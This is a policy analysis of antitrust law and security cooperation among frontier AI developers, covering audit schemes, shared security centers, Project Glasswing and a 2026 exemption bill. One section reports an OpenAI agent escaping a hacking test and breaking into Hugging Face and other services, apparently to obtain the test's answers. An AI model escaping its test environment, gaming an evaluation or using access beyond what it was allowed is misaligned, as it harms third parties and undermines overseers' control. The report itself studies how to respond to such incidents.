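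*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how a company can capture a standard. A private association publishes the electrical code that most American states and cities adopt as law. When the association considered approving plastic pipe for wiring, makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join and vote against the change. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic pipe's maker $3.8 million in damages, before tripling, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict although the steel makers had followed the association's rules. The Court reasoned that private standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the process keeps companies with an economic interest from biasing the result.

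A standard for protecting model weights could fail that test even if no one packed the vote. Three companies that own or rent enormous data centers might sincerely decide that safe storage requires a dedicated building with armed guards, a requirement that would price out most startups. The body would need to show that cheaper measures protect less well, or accept the ones that protect as well.

A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work, including checks on whether a product meets a standard, and a body that notifies the government is liable only for actual losses. To qualify, a body must be open and balanced and must offer an appeal. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so Google or OpenAI could still face triple damages for misusing SAFA.

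### A lawful audit scheme, step by step

A scheme for AI developers could borrow INPO's thoroughness and SWIFT's published controls, and use an outsider where INPO uses peers.

1. **Open the membership.** Any company that trains models above a stated level of capability may join, with fees based on revenue. A startup should not have to publish research or sit on committees to get an inspection.

2. **Publish the criteria.** Independent experts draft a minimum level of protection, invite comments and answer them in writing. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights, which set out five levels of security, would be a good starting point. Another could be the open assessment criteria planned by the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. No company or group of allied companies may hold enough votes to block a change.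 Members remain free to exceed the minimum and advertise that they do.

3. **Let the scheme hire the auditor.** Members pay into a common fund, and the scheme assigns an accredited firm to each developer and changes it every few years. The firm then has less reason to please the company it inspects. Its staff may not work for another developer for, say, a year afterward.

4. **Test the defenses on site.** The auditor reads policies, interviews staff and tries to break in. It might ask an ordinary engineer's account to copy a dummy file the size of the real weights and see whether anybody notices. Its notes stay on the developer's own machines, so that a thief cannot rob the auditor and get a map of every lab.

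5. **Limit what each reader sees.** The auditor acts as the clean team.

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The developer's security staff | Every finding and suggested repair |
| The developer's independent board committee | Serious findings and overdue repairs |
| Other developers | Whether the certificate is current, and general lessons with the source removed |
| Customers and insurers | The certificate and its date, and more if the developer agrees |

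6. **Provide an appeal.** A developer that fails gets written reasons, a chance to answer them and a second opinion from people with no stake in a competitor. *Northwest* does not strictly require this, but a court would find it easier to believe that the decision was about security.

Peers would probably be better inspectors, because people who defend model weights every day know which shortcuts tired engineers take, and few outsiders do. The scheme could hire former lab employees after a cooling-off period, or let current ones write test methods without visiting a rival. It would lose some of what makes INPO's teams good, but it would keep rivals out of each other's labs.

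In such a small group, even a general lesson may reveal which developer it came from. The auditor could wait to share it until that developer has fixed the flaw, unless another member is in immediate danger.

The benefit of audits depends heavily on which developers join. In the earlier example of five developers, an audit that halved the weak developer's risk would lower the yearly chance of at least one theft from 43% to about 31%. If that developer stayed out, halving the risk at the other four would lower the chance only to 37%.

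### What to do about a member that fails

The first response should be to help. INPO sends experts to struggling plants, and the scheme could similarly lend a developer outside specialists for a few months, paid for by the common fund. The strong members would spend little on this compared with what they could lose from a theft at the weak one. The developer would also get a deadline, perhaps 30 days for a flaw that an intruder could use immediately and six months for a job like rebuilding its access controls.

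If the lab misses the deadline, the auditor would tell the board committee. Directors warned in writing that their company's main asset is easy to steal will worry about shareholder lawsuits, and they can replace managers, as Philadelphia Electric's experience shows.

The certificate would then lapse, and customers, investors and insurers could draw their own conclusions. Suppose a policy pays a developer $1 billion if somebody steals its weights. At a 30% yearly chance of theft, the expected payout is $300 million a year, and at 5% it is $50 million. A fair premium would be $250 million a year lower for the safer company, and that saving would pay for a lot of security staff. Insurers have little experience pricing this risk, and a policy would not cover most of the harm to other people. But each insurer could use the audit without any agreement among the developers.

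A lapsed certificate would also help thieves choose a target. SWIFT reduces this risk partly by showing attestations only to banks that ask, and the scheme could similarly confirm a certificate privately to genuine customers. However, it could not hide a long lapse from a determined intelligence service. The risk is another reason to make repairs before announcing a lapse, and a reason not to publish scores that rank developers.

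Each of the other developers could decide on its own to withhold working jailbreaks from a member that fails its audit, but they should keep sending it attack warnings. Expelling the member would protect the certificate's reputation, which Responsible Care failed to do, but it would leave the worst-protected developer without an inspector.

The most effective punishment would be to cut off computing power to a developer that fails its audit, but members must not agree to do this. Google rents computers to other AI companies, and Nvidia, which signed the accord, makes the chips that most of them use. If SAFA's members and their suppliers agreed to serve only certified developers, a court would treat them like the gas utilities in *Radiant Burners*. A cloud provider could still require a certificate if it made the decision alone and for its own reasons.

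Only a government could lawfully order every supplier to stop, or stop the developer itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills now before Congress that would let officials block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organizations to assess the models. The third, the draft SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. If one of these became law and covered the theft of model weights as well as model behavior, a developer that ignored its auditor would have to answer to a regulator, as Peach Bottom's owner did.

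## Shared security operations and pooled defense

In a shared security operation, several companies pay for common staff, monitoring, tools or incident response. Thieves can come at any time, but an auditor spends only a week or two at a developer, and a small developer may have nobody watching its systems on a Saturday night. An ordinary information-sharing center warns a weak member and relies on it to act, whereas shared staff can do some of the work themselves.

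### Two shared centers for banks

Eight large American banks set up a joint analysis center in 2016 as a subsidiary of FS-ISAC. Its job was to study threats to the financial system as a whole and share the results with other banks through FS-ISAC, according to SecurityWeek's *FS-ISAC Launches Financial Systemic Analysis & Resilience Center*. In 2020 it became a separate organization, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), and took in energy companies, according to FS-ISAC's *FSARC to become ARC* (2020).

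ARC works for companies whose failure in a cyberattack could be catastrophic for the country. According to AFCEA's *Bridging the Gap Between the IC and Private Assets of National Importance*, a risk committee examines the systems these companies depend on, and ARC's staff keep a register of the main risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The staff therefore learn how a member's operations fit together, whereas an ISAC analyst can check a malicious address without knowing this.

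Legally, ARC is a business league, a type of nonprofit usually funded by its members' dues. It had 19 employees at the end of 2022, according to Intellispect's *Analysis And Resilience Center For Systemic Risk Inc*, and spent $9.93 million in 2023, according to ProPublica's page on the center's tax filings. No public figures show how many attacks its work has prevented. Small banks get its conclusions secondhand, so ARC helps the weakest banks mainly by protecting systems they also rely on.

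The Cyber Defence Alliance (CDA) in London is closer to a joint response team. Member banks fund it and in return get its pooled knowledge of the latest attack methods, according to *Lloyds joins new British banking cyber defense alliance*, a Reuters report in Business Insurance. Its analysts turn members' reports into intelligence that banks and the police can use, and help members deal with hacking, ransomware and fraud. Riehle's *Cooperation with UK's Cyber Defence Alliance Limited* describes the CDA's 2018 agreement with Europol, the EU's police agency, to run joint activities and exchange technical information.

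The CDA has grown from four banks to 13 since 2016, according to *Cyber Defence Alliance*, a case study by Crisis24, one of the CDA's suppliers. This growth suggests banks find membership worth paying for, but it doesn't show that they suffer fewer thefts. AI developers have no equivalent of Britain's Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre, which brings banks and officials together during an attack and which FS-ISAC took over in November 2025 (FS-ISAC, 2025).

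### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

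One set of results comes from a survey of some of the partners, and the other comes from Anthropic's own search of open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain.

| | Partners, April to July 2026 | Anthropic's open-source search, to November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | At least 129,000 verified | 37,966 possible flaws; outside firms checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 |
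| Reported to maintainers | No total published | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Fixed | Unknown | 629, or 12% of those reported |

The partners' total comes from The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), and the open-source figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the partners surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had patched, so nobody can calculate what share the partners fixed.

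VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure for open-source repairs, 0.6%, by dividing the 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger by all 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair because Anthropic had not yet reported most of those findings to anyone who could fix them. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products.

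Flaws are being found faster than they are fixed, as critics say. In October Anthropic said it could not check its findings fast enough, and it began letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). A weak AI developer could have the same trouble if it got a powerful scanner but had no one to read the output.

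Glasswing includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which compete with Anthropic by selling their own AI models, but the arrangement is not mutual because Anthropic owns the model, chose the partners and sets the terms. The partners agreed to share lessons with each other as far as they could, but they have no vote. In October Anthropic merged the program into a system of three access tiers and moved existing partners into the least restricted one. It generally requires organizations in the new system to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. A competitor that uses Claude to search its own code may therefore give Anthropic a record of unfixed flaws, although Anthropic planned an option without data retention.

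Having one company in control keeps the antitrust risk low, but it makes everyone else dependent on a company that the government has already forced to withdraw models once. Anthropic itself has suggested that an independent body might be best suited to run such work in the medium term.

Glasswing reduces weakest-link risk mainly by repairing software that many developers share. A fix to Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, also protects developers outside the program once they install the update. Developers who are slow to install it may be in more danger until they do, because attackers can study the update to learn what the flaw was.

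### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a test of its hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the test's answers. *OpenAI Autonomous Agent Exploits Hugging Face Data Pipeline*, an analysis by the security company Rescana, gives this timeline.

| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | The agent tries to leave OpenAI's test environment |
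| Saturday 11 | It begins breaking into Hugging Face |
| Monday 13 | Hugging Face contains the intrusion |
| Thursday 16 | Hugging Face announces it publicly |
| Saturday 18 to Sunday 19 | OpenAI finds supporting evidence in its logs |
| Monday 20 | The two companies start talking directly |
| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Some of this is disputed. Smith reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* that OpenAI told Reuters a similar account contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were.

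Hugging Face did most of what a company can do alone in response to the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it replaced the affected passwords and access keys, hired outside investigators, reported the attack to the police and told users how to protect themselves. The attack happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

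But Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. It had traces of the intrusion, while OpenAI had the agent's logs, and the two companies first spoke directly a week after containment. If every AI developer had received a description of the attack on July 13, OpenAI could have searched its logs several days sooner. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement would not have covered that description, because Hugging Face is not a member.

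Responding to an incident across companies therefore requires someone on call at each company and a way to compare records without handing them all over. It also requires a search for other victims. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported that the agent had used exposed credentials to reach accounts at four other services. Only OpenAI's records were likely to reveal all of the affected accounts.

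The companies also need to agree in advance on what happens when a member causes the damage. A developer that finds its own agent in the logs has to expect lawsuits and perhaps a criminal inquiry, so its lawyers may advise it to delay reporting the discovery. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, but Hugging Face had already reported a crime. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. A joint response agreement could require members to report such a discovery within, say, 24 hours. OpenAI's remedies include centralizing its incident response, according to its technical report.

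### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On July 27, six days after OpenAI's announcement, Nvidia and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build security tools that anyone can inspect and use. According to noze's *Open Secure AI Alliance*, which counted 37 organizations in the group, the founders argued that closed tools had blocked forensic analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Safeguards that stop a model from handling attack code can obstruct an investigator as well as an attacker. Anthropic's new access tiers make exceptions for incident response, but approval can take a few days, so a company needs to apply before it is attacked.

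The Open Secure AI Alliance plans to use open technology to find, fix and disclose flaws, and to make open models and agents safer to run. Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes a framework Nvidia contributed for testing and tracing what AI agents do. The founders listed in W.Media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) include Microsoft, Hugging Face, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike, but not Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI.

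Nvidia has a commercial interest here, since people who run open models need chips. Still, free tools suit small developers, and it is hard to accuse an alliance of shutting out competitors when it gives its work to everyone. Unlike the CDA, the alliance has not announced a staff that would come to a member's aid.

### A joint operations center for five labs

A security operations center is a team that watches a company's systems for signs of attack. Labs A to E, the five developers from the earlier example, could set one up as an independent nonprofit. The center's software would run inside each lab and send alerts to the center, while the full logs stayed at the lab. The 2015 Act already allows one company to monitor another's systems with written consent.

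Staffing one analyst's seat around the clock takes about five people, so a staff the size of ARC's could cover fewer than four seats. If the labs evenly split a budget equal to ARC's 2023 spending, each would pay about $2 million a year. Basing fees on revenue would reduce the amount paid by E, the weak lab.

The center would handle many kinds of information, and the labs would also be tempted to use it to make joint decisions. The table lists these uses from lowest to highest antitrust risk.

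| Information or decision | Antitrust risk | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious addresses and file fingerprints | Low | All five labs |
| Detection rules and repair instructions | Low | All five labs |
| Alerts from inside a lab's network | Moderate, since activity may reveal a training run | Clean team and that lab |
| Files from a break-in | Moderate, since they may include customer or model data | Clean team and that lab |
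| Security budgets and staffing | Moderate, since these are costs | Clean team only |
| Accounts suspected of distillation | High, since they identify customers | Clean team, in coded form |
| Test results for unreleased models | High, since they reveal the next product | Not sent to the center |
| Banning a customer or delaying a release | Highest | Each lab decides alone |

The clean team would be the center's own analysts, who should own no shares in any of the labs. Engineers on loan from the labs could write detection rules but not read a rival's alerts. Averages would not hide much among only five labs, because each could work out the group's total security spending and subtract its own budget to learn what the other four spend in total. Instead of sharing averages, the center could tell E privately that it needs three more people on its night shift.

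A clean team keeps information from leaking, but it can't make an unlawful agreement lawful. If all five labs agreed to drop any customer the center named, that would still be a boycott.

Suppose an intruder gets into Lab A at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. A's staff stop the attack, and the center's analysts write a rule to detect it, which reaches the other labs within minutes. The rule sets off an alarm at Lab E while everyone there is asleep. E has authorized the center in advance to disconnect suspicious machines, so an analyst disconnects the machine and then wakes E's head of security, who would not have seen an emailed warning until Monday.

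### The danger of one pooled target

That authority also makes the center worth attacking. In a hypothetical case, the center cuts E's yearly risk of a theft from 30% to 15% and the others' from 5% to 4%, but a thief who takes over the center can steal all five models.

| | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Expected number of models stolen |
|---|---|---|
| No center | 43% | 0.50 |
| Center that nobody breaches | 28% | 0.31 |
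| Center with a 5% yearly chance of a breach | 31% | 0.54 |

If the center's own yearly risk is 5%, it makes a theft less likely but increases the expected number of stolen models. It reduces the chance of any theft as long as its yearly risk is below about 21%, but it reduces the expected number of stolen models only if that risk is below about 4%. The 21% threshold matters more if the models are so similar that a thief gains little from a second one. The 4% threshold matters more if different thieves would get the models, or if each theft also exposes that lab's customers.

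Better design can reduce this trade-off. If the center can disconnect machines but cannot open the servers that hold the weights, a thief who takes over the center can see alerts and cause disruption but cannot use it to steal the five models. The labs could also require a second approval, from the affected lab, for any action beyond disconnecting a machine.

Shared blind spots are harder to eliminate. Suppose five labs each run their own detection system, and each system independently misses a certain kind of attack 20% of the time. If an intruder tries that attack on all five labs, the chance that nobody notices is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A better system run by the center might miss it only 5% of the time, which makes each lab safer. But if all five labs rely on that system alone, they all miss the attack together, so the chance that nobody notices rises to 5%. The same could happen if every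 lab used a single company's model to look for intruders.

The four stronger labs should therefore keep their own detection systems and use the center's as well, though they may be reluctant to pay for both. E would gain the most from the center, even if E relied on it almost entirely.

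## The 2026 bill to exempt AI security cooperation from antitrust law

The 2015 Act passed before any company had a frontier model, and its definitions fit jailbreaks and distillation poorly. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (D) and Jim Banks (R) introduced a bill written for AI, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (S. 5105). Representatives Bob Latta (R) and George Whitesides (D) introduced a companion bill in the House (H.R. 9914) the same day.

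Google was the only frontier developer among the bill's endorsers listed in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). The other endorsers included the health industry's information-sharing center and several AI safety groups.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* has two main protections. An information clause covers companies that exchange information or assistance about AI security risks. A delay clause covers companies that agree to delay or limit AI. Both apply only if the cooperation concerns at least one of six risks.

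### The six covered risks

| Risk | What the bill covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign theft or misuse | A covered nation, or an organization it controls, steals, distills, weaponizes or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A Chinese state company copies a model through false accounts |
| Weapons | AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A jailbroken chatbot helps to design a poison |
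| Infrastructure | AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health | An AI agent shuts down a power grid |
| Loss of control | AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or switch it off | An agent escapes from a test |
| Self-improvement | AI improves itself or other AI, creating a substantial risk of any of the harms above | A model secretly trains a successor that nobody can contain |
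| Unauthorized access | A weakness creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above, or benefits a covered nation | A flaw lets an intruder copy model weights |

The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The bill's definition of unauthorized access includes copying weights and systematic querying "designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities". This definition would remove much of the doubt about whether developers may warn each other about distillation.

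The bill would not cover every distiller. If a startup in Texas copied a model to sell a cheaper one, no covered nation would benefit, so the developers would have to show that the copying created a substantial risk of one of the other harms. But they would not always need to know who was behind a campaign before sharing a warning, because the bill defines a risk as the "potential" for harm. A warning about 400 suspicious accounts could qualify before the developers knew the operator's nationality.

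### Exchanging information or assistance

The information clause covers any information or assistance "relating to" a covered risk. Companies may use it to identify, test, investigate, prevent or reduce the risk. The 2015 Act covers only threat indicators, defensive measures and related help, so the bill would extend protection to test results showing that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

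Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel, and a company would not have to notify the government before giving it. The bill requires companies to notify the Justice Department in advance only of delays and other limits on AI. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), gives the impression that they must do so before any coordinated action.

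Like the 2015 Act, the information clause does not permit companies to fix prices, divide markets, monopolize, boycott, or exchange prices or costs. The 2015 Act also excludes customer lists and information about future competitive planning, but the bill omits both of these exclusions. Developers could therefore exchange lists of suspected distillation accounts with less worry that a court would call them customer lists. They could also tell each other when they plan to release a dangerous model, which might help defenders prepare, but rivals could use the dates to plan their own releases.

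The bill would protect companies only from antitrust law. A customer whose details appeared on a shared list could still sue for breach of privacy, unless the 2015 Act barred the suit. The bill also would not relax the export controls that make developers cautious about sending attack code to foreign employees.

### Coordinated delays

The delay clause would allow companies to agree to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. They would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

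Suppose Labs A, B and C each finish a model that is unusually good at breaking into hospital computers. They agree to offer the models only to hospital security teams for 60 days. Today that agreement could be a per se violation because it restricts output. Under the bill, the labs could send their notice on Monday and begin on Tuesday, because they would not have to get the department's approval or wait a set period.

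The department would have to keep the notice secret and could use it only in connection with an injunction. Secrecy makes sense if the notice describes an unrepaired flaw. But other customers might never learn that the three labs had agreed to keep them waiting, or that they had a reason to sue. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay, and its exemption has no expiration date, unlike the exemption in the 2015 Act.

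### What companies would have to prove

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a company must raise it in court and prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" that the relevant clause allows.

Under the bill, an action has an exclusive purpose if no more than an insubstantial part of it serves another purpose. Tax law has a similar test for charities, and in *Better Business Bureau v. United States* (1945) the Supreme Court held that a single substantial non-exempt purpose defeats that exemption, regardless of how many good purposes there are. If a court read the bill the same way, one executive's email welcoming a joint delay because it gave the sales team time to catch up could be very damaging. Stopping distillation also protects a developer's revenue, so the developer would have to argue that the revenue is a result of the security work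 and not a purpose of it.

A company that receives information or assistance must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses. Otherwise it loses the exemption, but the company that sent the information does not. A clean team would be an obvious control, but a startup with 30 employees might not have enough people for one. Its exemption could then depend on whether courts expected less of small companies.

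The companies would have to prove that the exemption applies, so it would not stop a customer from suing, and judges would often have to let the customer see the companies' internal messages before ruling on it. However, the companies would keep every defense they have now, so a suit over sharing malicious network addresses would probably fail before a judge had to consider the exemption.

The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would not block the injunction if the companies failed to prove good faith and exclusive purpose. Even if they proved both, the attorney general could win by showing that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. In the hospital example, the department might argue that the delay left other hospitals unable to find and repair their own flaws. It could not stop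 a sincere delay merely because customers paid more or got a worse product.

### Where the ban on boycotts applies

The bill's list of unprotected conduct, including price-fixing and boycotts, applies only to the information clause. It clarifies that the clause does not permit this conduct, but does not itself prohibit it, leaving that to existing law. The sponsors describe the list more broadly, stating in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) that the bill "explicitly prohibits" price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts.

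The drafters may have left the delay clause off the list because a general ban on anticompetitive agreements could have canceled the clause's protection, since any agreement to hold back a product restricts competition. But they could have kept the bans on price-fixing and boycotts while still allowing delays.

Companies that agreed on prices would probably gain nothing from the omission, since a price is not a limit on the release or use of AI, and they could hardly prove that they fixed it only for security. Dividing a market is different because companies can do it by limiting releases. For example, Lab A could agree to offer its new model only to banks, and Lab B to offer its own only to hospitals. They might have a security reason, such as letting each lab check its customers more carefully, but neither banks nor hospitals could choose between the labs. The labs' main obstacle would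 be proving that security was their exclusive purpose.

The delay clause also refers to limiting "artificial intelligence" without specifying that companies may limit only their own. Read literally, it could cover an agreement by several companies to limit what another company trains or uses.

### Five test cases

| Case | Information clause | Delay clause |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing theft indicators | Protects it | Not needed |
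| Lending security staff to a weaker lab | Protects it | Not needed |
| Mutual audit | Protects the inspection, but not a duty to meet a standard | Might protect a promise to pause training until repairs are finished |
| Joint ban on a suspected distiller | Protects the warning, but probably not the ban | Doubtful |
| Expelling a lab that fails a security standard | Does not protect the expulsion | Doubtful if suppliers also cut off the lab |

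Developers can already share most indicators of weight theft under the 2015 Act. The bill would also protect warnings that do not yet involve a computer, such as a report of a bribe offered at a conference, because such a report plainly relates to a possible theft. A frontier developer should easily be able to show that a thief could use its model for cyberattacks, even if the thief does not work for a covered nation.

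The bill covers lending security staff almost as clearly, because it defines assistance to include personnel. Suppose Lab A lends three engineers to Lab E, the weakest of the five labs in the earlier example. The engineers will learn about E's systems, so A also receives information and needs controls on how it uses that information. The labs should be careful about discussing E's security budget, since the clause does not protect exchanges of cost information. If A asked E to promise not to hire the engineers, ordinary antitrust law would apply to the promise.

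A mutual audit consists largely of exchanging information, and the bill lists testing and evaluating among the permitted purposes. Inspectors would have to limit themselves to the risks the bill covers. If they looked at a rival's training methods out of curiosity, they could endanger the exemption for the whole visit.

An agreement to repair whatever the inspectors find is harder to fit into the bill, because a promise to make repairs is neither information nor assistance. In its statement of support, Google welcomed a chance to collaborate on standards and benchmarks. The information clause would cover companies that exchange test methods or draft standards together, but it does not clearly protect an agreement that every member must meet those standards. A reasonable minimum standard is usually lawful even without an exemption. If the agreement required a lab to stop training until it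 repaired a serious flaw, developers might also use the delay clause, since that requirement would limit training.

The word "boycotting" causes the most trouble when developers jointly ban a suspected distiller. The information clause lets one developer send its evidence to the others, and each may then decide on its own to ban the suspect's accounts. An agreement among all five developers to ban them looks like a group boycott, which the clause does not permit.

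The labs could argue that "boycott" has a narrower meaning. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court interpreted the word in an exception to the insurance industry's antitrust exemption. It held, by five votes to four, that insurers do not boycott a customer merely by agreeing on the terms on which they will sell a policy, but do if they refuse unrelated business to pressure the customer. Labs that refused to sell model access to a distiller could reply that they were only enforcing a term of the sale. But most people would call a total refusal to serve a named company a boycott, so the labs could easily lose.

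Their other option would be to send the department a notice and rely on the delay clause. A ban limits one customer's use of AI, and the clause mentions "use" without excluding boycotts. A court that followed the wording strictly might accept this argument, because Congress excluded boycotts only in the information clause. But no lawyer could confidently advise the labs to go ahead. An opponent would answer that the delay clause concerns limits on a model, not on a particular customer, and that the sponsors promised boycotts would stay illegal. The Supreme Court has also said repeatedly that courts should interpret antitrust exemptions narrowly.

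If the labs won that argument, an innocent customer could lose access to every leading model and have no antitrust claim for damages. The bill requires the labs to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, but does not expressly require their suspicion to be correct. A company they mistook for a Chinese front would have to rely on other laws, such as contract law.

The information clause would not cover expelling Lab E from a security group for failing its standard, because the clause covers exchanging information and expulsion withholds it. Members would have to defend the expulsion under existing law, as the office-supply cooperative did in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*. They would have a good chance of winning if E could still compete without the group's warnings. The bill would not help them if a court considered the expulsion a boycott.

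The answer changes if cloud companies and chip makers join the agreement and stop supplying E. Cutting off E's computing power would limit its development and training of AI, both of which the delay clause lists. The suppliers could therefore try to use the bill to protect the kind of exclusion that the Supreme Court condemned in *Radiant Burners*. The department could ask for an injunction if the cutoff increased the overall risk, perhaps because E could no longer afford to protect the weights it already had. But if the cutoff reduced the risk of theft, the harm to E and its customers would not be enough for an injunction.

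Congress could resolve much of this uncertainty by applying the ban on boycotts to both clauses and allowing companies to limit only their own models. It could decide separately whether to permit joint bans on foreign distillers and what protection to give customers banned by mistake.

### Legislation or agency guidance

Supporters of the bill accept that guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would be useful. A Just Security article argues that it would not be enough, because a statement of how federal agencies intend to use their powers does not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. The 2014 statement on cyber threats had the same gap. The article is not a neutral source, since contributors to the bill wrote it.

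The bill would solve most of the state-law problem. It adopts the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust laws, which includes state laws to the extent that they are consistent with the federal ones, and adds that state laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". A state attorney general could still argue that a stricter state law conflicts with federal law and therefore falls outside the exemption.

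Just Security also considers the existing alternatives too slow or too formal. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust risk for joint ventures that notify the government, but it suits companies with a formal contract better than researchers who need to share information the same day.

The case for protecting delays is that a company would lose ground to its rivals by waiting alone. Several companies might want to give officials more than the 30 days of access before release that a recent executive order requests. A joint commitment would solve the problem, but guidance probably could not make it safe from a private suit. The same is true of a joint decision to limit early access in order to slow distillation.

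However, existing law already permits narrow security sharing, as the energy industry's program and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement show. Just Security concedes that some sharing about AI security risks is presumably legal now. Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted preferred guidance to a statutory exemption.

This objection is strong for sharing theft indicators and lending staff. There the bill would mainly reassure company lawyers, though that could still help a small lab that cannot afford a long legal review. The objection is weaker for distillation, many jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, which the 2015 Act either may not cover or does not cover. It fails for joint delays, which may be illegal per se under existing law. Congress could pass the information clause without the delay clause, since neither depends on the other. That would help the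 weakest developers with less risk to competition than passing both.

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state can authorize safety coordination without a federal exemption. Under the doctrine the Supreme Court set out in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), federal antitrust law does not prevent states from replacing competition with regulation. The doctrine protects private companies only if the state adopts a clear policy and actively supervises what they do. Merely permitting developers to make their own agreements would not be enough. The state would need officials who understood frontier AI well enough to review those agreements.

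### The Latta amendment of June 2026

Latta had proposed an earlier version in June, apparently for the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) covers much the same risks as the July bill but differs from it in several ways.

| | Latta amendment, June 18 | Bill, July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for delays | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay | Coordinating or agreeing on the delay itself |
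| Who receives notice | The attorney general and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| How companies lose the exemption | They fail to prove their case, or either agency decides they lack good faith or are acting in an unreasonably anticompetitive way | They fail to prove their case; a court may also stop conduct that increases the risks overall |
| Infrastructure risk | Includes harm to national economic security | Leaves out economic security |
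| Self-improvement | A "reasonable" risk of serious harm | A "substantial" risk of serious harm |
| Distillation | Named as a form of unauthorized access | Also named alongside theft by a covered nation |

The June wording protected discussion of a joint delay but did not expressly protect the agreement that would normally follow, so companies might have been free to plan a delay they could not safely carry out. The July bill protects the agreement too. It also removes the agencies' power to end the exemption on their own, a power that would have left companies unsure how long their protection would last. However, it narrows two of the risks.

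Both versions of the bill apply the ban on boycotts only to the information clause, so a late drafting slip cannot explain its absence from the delay clause. That absence mattered less in the June version, because the delay clause then covered only exchanges and either agency could withdraw protection from anticompetitive conduct.

Schiff and Banks offered an intermediate version as an amendment to the Senate's defense bill. The amendment is dated July 13 and appears in the Congressional Record pages that begin with *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). It kept Latta's narrower protection for delays but required notice only to the attorney general. Ten days later, Schiff and Banks introduced the separate bill with the broader protection.

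### Status in December 2026

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House version went to the House Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists no later action. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) reports that the Senate version went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. As far as the public record shows, neither committee had held a hearing or a vote on the bill.

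The House bill has six Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but it may be harder to pass because the companies separately requested a much broader exemption. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

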